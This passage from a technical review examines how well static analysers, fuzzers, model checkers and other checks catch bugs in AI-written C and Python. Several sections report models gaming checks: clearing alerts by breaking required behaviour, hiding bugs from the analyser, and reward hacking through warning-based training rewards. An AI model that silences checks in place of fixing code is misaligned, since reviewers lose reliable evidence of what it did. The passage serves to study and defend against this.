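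Fifteen developers reviewed 2,397 revisions of Python files that had passed the analyser, in this case CodeQL, and rejected 55% of them. They still rejected 48% of the 1,756 revisions to which GPT-4 had given its highest score. Showing developers only these 1,756 would have filtered out 37% of the bad revisions, but also 14% of the good ones.

Reviewers had instructions to reject unrelated changes, even an added print statement, and anything they were unsure about, so not every rejected revision was a failed repair. CodeQL's checks were also mostly about code quality rather than memory, and a current model would probably be a better judge than GPT-4. Even so, human reviewers rejected more than half of the revisions that passed the analyser's checks.

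### When models follow the warnings

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) studied how an analyser's warnings affect the security of AI-written Python. It used two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, with two versions of the Qwen2.5 model and the more capable DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

The researchers' own two methods, Comment and Steering, run Semgrep on the code after every line. When Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code and shows the alert to the model, which then continues. Comment puts the alert in a code comment, and Steering puts it in the instructions. The researchers also tested existing methods that revise finished programs. In one of these, FDSP, the model proposes and applies fixes until the analyser reports nothing.

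They measured security without the analysers, using security tests for one set of tasks, attacks on a running server for another, and a language model as judge for the third. Each set revealed a different problem.

On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model, but the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. Even if a model had fixed every flagged program, more than 94% of the insecure programs would have remained insecure.

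On BaxBench, Semgrep's most common alert was against listening on the address 0.0.0.0, which the task required because each program had to accept connections from outside its container. Under steering, the models were told to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases where the unguided program had worked.

The resulting servers were usually unreachable, which also protected them from attack. With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of successfully attacked programs from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that both worked and resisted attack also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. Someone looking only at alerts and attacks would have concluded that the programs had improved.

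RiskyPy should have suited the analysers best, because its developers chose tasks on which the analysers raise alerts. The table shows how each method changed DeepSeek's results there, in percentage points:

| Method | Working programs with no alert | Working programs judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +43.8 | +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +48.4 | +9.1 |
| Comment | +12.3 | −6.8 |
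| Steering | +47.0 | +11.9 |

The share of working programs without an alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons across the three models. The share judged secure rose significantly in only two, DeepSeek using FDSP with Bandit and DeepSeek using Steering. For the Qwen models, it changed by between −4.6 and +0.5 points. DeepSeek's gains may have little to do with the analysers, because asking it to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser produced a gain of 11.0 points.

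The security judgements on RiskyPy are noisy. Two experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge agreed with each of them a little more often than that. This noise can hide small improvements, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more between the two columns.

### Which of these problems affect Pulse

Semgrep and Bandit mainly match patterns in code, whereas Pulse follows the program's execution paths, so some of the results apply to Pulse more directly than others.

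The problem seen on SecEvalPlus applies fully to repair loops. A loop built on Pulse won't prompt the model to fix an out-of-bounds write or a missing permission check, because Pulse doesn't report either.

The problem on BaxBench applies less to Pulse's main checks, because no sensible task requires a use after free, whereas a task may require a server to listen on a certain address. The problem could matter more for the optional infinite-loop check, which sometimes flags loops that are meant to run forever. A model that changed the code to clear such an alert might make a server exit after its first request.

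False leak reports are also risky. In the earlier OpenSSL example, Pulse-X wrongly reported that `init_data` leaked a lock. If a model responded by freeing the lock, `ctx` would still hold a pointer to the freed memory. Pulse might not report this error, because it had already failed to track that pointer. Zhang and colleagues warn that repairing a false leak can also cause a double free. It would be safer to let the model dispute a report, as Lunghi and colleagues suggest, by explaining why the code is already correct.

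On RiskyPy, the drop in alerts overstated the improvement in security, and the same could happen with any analyser that has gaps. Nobody has measured how large this difference would be for Pulse. It may well be smaller, since Pulse's reports on real code are more often true.

### Why silence means less after a repair

A revision can remove a report without removing the bug. Here is a function that originally leaked `buf`, with two lines that a model might add:

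```c
static char *last;                 /* added */

void record(char c) {
    char *buf = malloc(100);
    if (buf == NULL) return;
    buf[0] = c;
    last = buf;                    /* added */
}
```

When `record` ends, the program can still reach the block through `last`, so it hasn't leaked by the rule Le and colleagues describe. But the next call overwrites `last` and loses the previous block. An analysis of `record` alone would report nothing, though Pulse might find the leak in a function that calls `record` twice. Other revisions could exploit Pulse's search limits, for example by moving the faulty line after a long loop or passing the block to an unknown function.

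Pulse can accept a wrong patch even when no model intends to deceive it. EffFix assembles its patches from a grammar, and Pulse still accepted some wrong ones. A loop that keeps any revision that removes the report will accumulate hidden bugs. If each revision has a 20% chance of fixing the bug and a 10% chance of only hiding it, then after one attempt 10% of the buggy functions contain a hidden bug and 70% still have a report. If the loop continues until every report is gone, a third of the functions end up with a hidden bug.

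The earlier example of 1,000 functions, 340 of them buggy, shows how this affects a clean run. Suppose that a loop finds an accepted patch for all 289 functions that Pulse reported and that 32% of the patches are wrong, as in the 2025 version of EffFix's results:

| Functions with no report | Number | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first time | 711 | 51 | 7% |
| Passed after a repair | 289 | 93 | 32% |
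| All | 1,000 | 144 | 14% |

The loop has reduced the number of faulty functions from 340 to 144, but a function with no report is now twice as likely to be faulty as it was before the repairs. The 32% comes from a search tool working on old bugs, and some of its wrong patches may have fixed the memory error while breaking something else. A good current model might do much better. Whatever the true rate is, a reviewer should know which functions passed only after a repair and read those more carefully.

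### Training on an analyser's reports

Developers can also use an analyser during training, by rewarding a model more for code with fewer warnings. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained four small code models with several kinds of reward, including one based on the Python checker Pylint. Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a reward based on whether each edit adds or removes compiler diagnostics. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) also uses program analysis in training. These methods use other tools, but a developer could build a similar reward from Pulse's reports.

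If a reward depended only on the absence of warnings, a model could earn it with an empty program. *SLMFix* (2025) trains a small model to correct errors in specialised languages. Its reward combines the result of a static validator with a measure of similarity to a correct program. Passing the validator counts for more while most of the model's programs fail it, and the weight shifts to similarity as more of them pass. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards for code generation on running the code whenever an oracle is available.

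Training a model on Pulse's reports could have a more lasting effect than a repair loop, because it changes everything the model writes afterwards rather than a single program. The model might learn to avoid memory errors, which would make its code safer. But if part of what it learned was to write errors in forms that Pulse misses, Pulse's recall on its code would fall, and recall figures from other models' code would no longer apply.

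### Independent checks and the original behaviour

These problems are a reason to add other checks to the loop, not to abandon it. A revision that hides a bug from Pulse may still fail a test or look wrong to a reviewer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution for training a coding model on tests. Another model checked each submission that passed the tests for evidence that it had exploited them, and submissions judged to have done so earned no reward.

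The second check has to be able to catch what the first one misses. When Lunghi and colleagues used Semgrep to guide the models, Bandit's alerts also fell. The researchers treat this as weak evidence of better security because the two analysers share rules for the most common patterns. Similarly, a second memory analyser would add little to Pulse if it also did not check array bounds.

Comparing the revised code with the original can catch different mistakes. *EffFix* does this by preferring patches that don't change the other paths or the returned values. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) applies the idea to security. In 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o, the model sometimes removed protective code, such as input checks, without triggering any analyser rule. The researchers' system identifies such protections beforehand and rejects revisions that remove them, which reduced this kind of damage from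 20.8% to 2.1%.

This works best when an agent is repairing established code, because the old behaviour is mostly right and any change beyond the fix is suspicious. For a function a model has just written, the only original is the model's first draft. A comparison can show that the repair preserved what the draft did, but if the draft sorted an array incorrectly, the repaired version will too.

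## What other checks can establish about the code Pulse passes

Code that Pulse passes can still write outside an array, overflow an integer or return the wrong answer. Other checks can look for these faults without a test suite, but most need a harness, a small program that calls the code under review and supplies its inputs.

### Proving that array accesses are in bounds

Frama-C is an open-source framework for analysing C programs. Its Eva plug-in works out which values each variable might have at each point, and raises an alarm if an operation could go wrong with any of them. The set may include values that never occur, but it includes every value that does. An operation without an alarm therefore can't cause a run-time error, according to Frama-C's *Eva, an Evolved Value Analysis*. This makes Eva sound for proving the absence of such errors, which Pulse is not.

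Interval analysis is the simplest way to do this. Take a loop that clears an array:

```c
int a[10];
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

1. Before the loop, `i` is 0, so its interval is [0, 0].
2. Each pass adds 1, so the interval grows to [0, 1], then [0, 2]. Following this growth one step at a time would be slow for a long loop, so the analyser jumps ahead and tries [0, +∞].
3. The body runs only if `i < 10`, so inside the body the interval is [0, 9].
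4. After `i++`, the interval is [1, 10]. Adding the starting value gives [0, 10], which the loop condition cuts back to [0, 9]. The interval has stopped changing, so it covers every pass.

The array has positions 0 to 9, so every access is in bounds. The analyser proves this without following all ten passes, and the same steps would work for a million passes. If the condition were `i <= 10`, the interval in the body would be [0, 10], and the analyser would raise an alarm. *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026) shows Eva doing this on a nearly identical loop.

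Here is a harmless variant that fills the array backwards:

```c
int j = 9;
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    a[j] = 0;
    j--;
}
```

In the array access, `j` runs from 9 down to 0. But the loop condition limits only `i`, and separate intervals don't record that `i + j` is always 9. The interval for `j` therefore extends below zero, and the analyser warns about a negative index that the program never uses. Eva has options that can remove such alarms, for example by unrolling the loop or by tracking relations between variables, but someone has to choose them.

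Arrays whose size varies cause similar trouble. In a post on a question-and-answer site, *frama c array accesses with non deterministic sizes*, hpacheco describes a program that allocates one or two bytes and writes to the last one. An older version of Eva couldn't prove that the write was safe, although it could when the size was fixed at either one or two.

Eva can check for several errors that Pulse can miss, including out-of-bounds accesses, integer overflow and division by zero, but it needs an entry point, realistic inputs and descriptions of any missing library functions. Bühler and colleagues recommend it mainly for embedded or similar code. Their example, a cryptographic hash function, allocates no memory dynamically and calls few library functions, so it is easier to analyse than most applications.

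### Letting a language model build the harness

A reviewer who gets hundreds of false alarms may want a language model to sort them. This is risky because dismissing a warning means claiming that no execution can cause the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evident, a tool that has the model build a harness and uses Eva to decide whether to dismiss the warning.

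One of their examples is a bug in an Android audio driver. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
int items[16];

int put(long value) {
    if (value > 16) return -1;
    int n = value;
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = 0;
    return 0;
}
```

A large negative `value` can pass the check that seems to keep `n` at 16 or below. `value` has 64 bits and `n` has 32, so the number can become positive when the program copies it into `n`. For example, −(2³² − 17) becomes 17, and the loop then writes to `items[16]`, just past the end. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

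A harness built by a model could contain the same mistaken assumption that `value` is between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, although the driver still had the bug. Evident therefore gives every number that the harness supplies the full range of its C type. It also checks that the harness hasn't narrowed those ranges, that Eva reaches the suspicious line, and that the harness doesn't bypass part of the path in the original warning. If a harness fails and the model can't repair it, Evident keeps the warning.

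The researchers tested Evident on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. With four different models, it ruled out between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms and kept every confirmed bug. They also tested BugLens, an earlier filter, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both of which let the model decide. With GPT-5.5, the results were:

| Method | Who decides | False alarms ruled out | Real bugs lost |
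|---|---|---|---|
| Evident | Eva | 102 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| BugLens | The model | 127 of 160 | 14 of 40 |
| Codex | The model | 124 of 160 | 18 of 40 |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | The model | 123 of 160 | 11 of 40 |

BugLens and both versions of Codex had higher overall accuracy than Evident, but accuracy can be misleading when missing a bug is worse than reading a false alarm. Evident also lost bugs when the model had more control. It lost nine when GPT-5.5 could choose the input ranges and the tool skipped its checks on the harness, and four when GPT-5.5 saw Eva's results and made the final decision.

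Evident lost none of 40 bugs, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the bugs came from the same detector. The checks also can't prove that a harness preserves every relevant execution. With GPT-5.5, building a harness cost about $0.50, and processing a warning took about ten minutes, mostly because of Eva.

Evident starts from a warning, so it can't find a bug in code that no tool has flagged. It could help most when run after a checker that reports too much, such as Infer's `bufferoverrun` with its less certain grades turned on. Li and colleagues tested Evident only on warnings from two other detectors.

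### Checking every path up to a limit

A bounded model checker unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and translates the result into one logical formula. The formula has a solution only if some input leads to an error within that limit. A solver then either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

Like a bounded model checker, Pulse limits loop iterations, but it also drops paths. The model checker would include all 32 paths of the earlier function `pick` in its formula, so it would find the crash that a search limited to 20 paths could miss.

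A clean result normally covers only executions within the loop limit. If the tool also proves that no loop can exceed that limit, the result is a full proof that the code is free of the errors the tool checks for. Many users turn off this extra check because it fails on any loop with no fixed maximum number of iterations.

The largest studies of AI-written C used ESBMC, a bounded model checker that looks for bounds errors and overflows as well as null dereferences, leaks and uses after free. Mahmud and colleagues cite two collections of such programs, FormAI and FormAI-v2. ESBMC labelled as vulnerable 51.2% of the 112,000 programs in FormAI, all written by GPT-3.5, and at least 62.1% of the 331,000 programs in FormAI-v2, written by nine models.

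These percentages are little evidence of a problem specific to AI-written code. When Mahmud and colleagues ran ESBMC on their C++ contest programs, it found violations in 57% of the AI-written programs for which it reached a verdict and in 60% of the human-written ones. Most of the violations were arithmetic overflows. ESBMC assumes a program can receive any input, so many of its counterexamples use numbers that the contest rules exclude. A harness that states the allowed ranges should remove those counterexamples.

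ESBMC also failed to reach a verdict on 60% of the programs. It hit the limit of one minute per program on 34% and couldn't read 26%. In a trial on the unedited programs, searching deeper by doubling both the loop limit and the time limit reduced the share with a verdict from 21.7% to 16.8%.

In 99 programs, ESBMC found no violation within its limit of ten loop passes, but running the program produced an error. One of these programs counts the passes of a loop in an `int`. For some large inputs, the loop runs more than 2³¹ times, so the counter overflows long after the tenth pass.

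ESBMC replaces the C++ standard library with its own simplified models. When *Decalage* (2026) applied ESBMC to code from small language models, most of the reported violations were in the library models. A reviewer should therefore check where a violation is before attributing it to the generated code.

### One set of summaries for bugs and proofs

Someone who wants both Pulse's bug reports and a proof of safety currently has to analyse the code twice, because each task needs a different kind of summary. Pulse's summaries can leave out paths, so they can't be used to prove safety. A verifier's summaries may include states that never occur, which could lead to false bug reports.

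Maksimović, Cronjäger and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Separation Logic*, propose summaries that avoid both problems. An exact triple describes all the final states that the code can reach and no others. For the earlier program that sets `y` to 42 if `x` is even, an exact triple is:

```
(y = 0)  c  (ok: (x is even and y = 42) or (x is odd and y = 0))
```

A verifier can use this triple to prove that `y` never ends at 7, and a bug finder can use it to prove that `y` can end at 42. But the analysis can no longer save time by dropping a path or discarding a detail. For the Bluetooth function with more than 2,000 summary entries, it would have to account for all of them.

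Exact descriptions can also be awkward to write. Suppose a function adds an element to the front of a linked list. It is usually described as returning the old list with the new element first. This isn't exact, because it also allows the old elements to have moved to new addresses, which never happens. An exact description must include the addresses. Maksimović and colleagues recommend the method mainly for critical, self-contained code that many programs share, such as data-structure libraries.

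Outcome logic offers more freedom. Zilberstein, Saliling and Silva (2024), in *Outcome Separation Logic*, describe a program that allocates a cell and writes to it without checking for null:

```
⟨emp⟩  x = malloc(...); *x = 1;  ⟨(ok: x ↦ 1) ⊕ (er: x = null)⟩
```

The symbol ⊕ means that both outcomes can happen. A Hoare triple with "or" in this position would allow the error without showing that any run reaches it. A bug finder that doesn't need the successful outcome can replace it with ⊤, which stands for any collection of outcomes, including none:

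```
⟨emp⟩  x = malloc(...); *x = 1;  ⟨(er: x = null) ⊕ ⊤⟩
```

A correctness analysis could produce full summaries, and a bug finder could reuse them while following only one outcome at a time. A correctness analysis couldn't reuse a bug finder's summaries in the same way, because a summary containing ⊤ doesn't show what else the program might do.

The 2024 paper gives algorithms for both analyses but presents them as a proof of concept for a small C-like language. Earlier versions of outcome logic could handle loops only by unrolling them a limited number of times, but Zilberstein added rules for loops of any length in a 2025 article. He also reports there that Pulse doesn't rely on any feature unique to incorrectness logic, and that a logic contained in outcome logic could describe it equally well. Moving Pulse's theory to outcome logic may therefore be fairly easy, but the tool would still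 have to stop dropping paths before its summaries could prove code safe. For now, a reviewer who wants both kinds of result has to run separate tools.

### Running the code

Sanitizers check a program as it runs, and each detects different errors. According to *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), AddressSanitizer detects out-of-bounds accesses and uses after free, MemorySanitizer detects reads of uninitialised memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects errors such as integer overflow. None of them needs an expected output. AddressSanitizer typically halves a program's speed, according to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* page.

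A fuzzer can supply the inputs that sanitizers need by running the program on random data or on altered copies of valid inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it further. *SAFuzz* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for AI-written code, identifies the main difficulties as writing the harness and deciding how long to fuzz each program.

Fuzzing runs the real library functions, so it avoids Pulse's assumptions about unknown functions. It can also find hangs. But a clean result covers only the inputs the fuzzer tried, usually a tiny share of the possible ones. Bühler and colleagues calculate that trying every input to a function with two 32-bit arguments would take about 600 years, even at a billionth of a second per run.

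Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used fuzzing to compare AI-written and human-written C. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new versions of ten Linux programs, including `grep`, `less` and `make`, from their manuals. The researchers fuzzed both versions of each program and traced every failure to its cause:

| Version | Crashes | Hangs |
|---|---|---|
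| Human-written | 15 | 4 |
| AI-written | 2 | 3 |

Both crashes in the AI-written programs came from existing libraries. One of the hangs came from an inefficient algorithm the model wrote, which took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file. However, these programs had already been through many rounds of security auditing by agents with sanitizers and other tools available, and a person had supervised the work, so they were not first drafts.

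The results are good evidence that careful AI-written C can now have few memory errors, but they also show that fuzzing can miss absent features, because these don't cause crashes. In the AI-written `less`, eleven command-line options did nothing, and this went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The new `make` passed all the tests that the agents had written and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program.

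Leaving out a feature can even improve a program's fuzzing results. The human-written shell `dash` crashed on an unusual nested command. The AI-written version didn't support that construction, so it reported a syntax error instead of crashing.

Sanitizers and bounded model checking also tend to find different bugs. Among the C++ programs that Mahmud and colleagues could run on tests, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. Some of the difference comes from ESBMC's timeouts and unrealistic inputs, but a clean result from one tool is still not a good reason to skip the other.

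### Using a memory-safe language

Writing the code in Rust prevents many of the errors that Pulse looks for. Every value in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. The compiler rejects any ordinary reference that could outlive the value it points to, which prevents use-after-free errors. Ordinary references can't be null, and similar rules prevent data races.

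The compiler can't predict every array position, so Rust checks most of them as the program runs. An out-of-bounds access causes a panic, a controlled failure that usually stops the program. This protects memory, but a server that panics may still go down. Safe Rust also allows memory leaks, for example when two objects each prevent the other from being freed. Integer overflow wraps around by default in optimised builds.

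An `unsafe` block permits operations that the compiler can't check:

```rust
let a = [1, 2, 3];
let i = 3;
let x = unsafe { *a.get_unchecked(i) };
```

This code compiles even though position 3 is past the end of the array. The programmer is responsible for making sure the position is valid. A mistake in an `unsafe` block can corrupt data that safe code uses elsewhere, and calls into C libraries carry the same risk. A reviewer of AI-written Rust should look for new `unsafe` blocks, especially any the agent added after the compiler rejected its first attempt.

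If a Rust program contains no `unsafe` code and the libraries it uses are sound, successful compilation is much stronger evidence of memory safety than a clean Pulse run is for a C program. The main drawback is having to rewrite existing code. *SafeTrans* (2025), a study of whether language models can translate C into Rust, ran ESBMC on the original C and found 10,375 potential vulnerabilities in 2,653 programs, about four per program. A translation could remove many such errors, but it could also change what the program does, and the compiler wouldn't detect that.

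### Comparing several answers to the same task

None of these checks can recognise a wrong result unless someone has described the right one. The incoherence method of Valentin and colleagues can detect some wrong results by comparing several programs that a model writes for the same task. It uses two probabilities:

```
E = the chance that a random program is wrong on a random input
I = the chance that two random programs disagree on a random input

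I ≤ 2E
```

The error, *E*, is the probability that a program is wrong, and measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Running the programs is enough to estimate the incoherence, *I*, which is the probability that two of them disagree. Two programs disagree only if at least one is wrong, so *I* can't exceed 2*E*. If the programs disagree 20% of the time, the error must therefore be at least 10%.

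Shared mistakes can make the true error much higher than this minimum. Suppose that, on some input, 90% of the programs return the same wrong answer and the rest are right. Two programs picked at random then disagree only 18% of the time, as often as they would if 10% were wrong.

When Valentin and colleagues found no disagreement between the programs generated for a task, the average error fell from 30% to 19% on one set of Python problems and from 11% to 5% on the other. Agreement is therefore a modest reason for confidence. Generating more programs exposes more errors, but with diminishing returns. On the 426 tasks in the first set, comparing two GPT-4o programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors for about $2, ten revealed 72% for about $9, and fifty revealed 81% for about $44.

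These were short functions, and Tambon and Papadakis point out in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* that generating several versions is hard to scale to larger programs. In their method, a model writes inputs based on the task description, the program runs on them, and a model judges whether each output fits the description. The judging model never sees the code, so the code can't mislead it. It can still misjudge an output, and the method has no guarantee against false positives. The method also discards inputs that crash the program, so it can't replace a memory check.

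### One function after each check

Suppose that a model wrote this function:

```c
/* Returns the average of n scores, rounded to the nearest whole number.
   n is from 1 to 100, and each score is from 0 to 100. */
int average(const int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum / n;
}
```

Pulse reports nothing, because it doesn't check array bounds and holds back the possible null dereference of `a`. The loop reads one element too many, so AddressSanitizer reports an error as soon as a harness supplies a block of exactly `n` scores. The reviewer changes `<=` to `<` and continues with the corrected function. The later checks should then go as follows:

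| Check | Expected result | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | No report | Array bounds, overflow, the returned value |
| Fuzzing with sanitizers | Finds the extra read, then nothing after the fix | Inputs that the fuzzer didn't try, the returned value |
| Bounded model checking, limit of ten passes | No violation | Arrays of 11 to 100 scores, the returned value |
| Eva, with a separate call for each `n` from 1 to 100 | No alarm if it unrolls the loop | Whether callers respect the limits, the returned value |
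| Comparison with nine more programs for the same task | Depends on the other programs | Any mistake that all ten share |

The harness for Eva gives each array exactly `n` elements and each score the interval [0, 100]. If Eva unrolls the loop, it shows that `sum` never exceeds 10,000. Otherwise, the interval for `sum` could keep growing, and Eva might warn about an overflow that can't happen. A bounded model checker with a limit of 100 loop passes could prove the same bound, because `n` can't exceed 100. Neither proof covers a caller that passes zero for `n`, which would cause a division by zero.

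The function still has a bug. Dividing two integers in C drops the fraction, so the function returns 2 for the scores 2, 3 and 3, whose average of about 2.67 should round to 3. The comparison reveals this if at least one of the other nine programs rounds correctly. If all ten drop the fraction, someone has to read the description and work out an example by hand.
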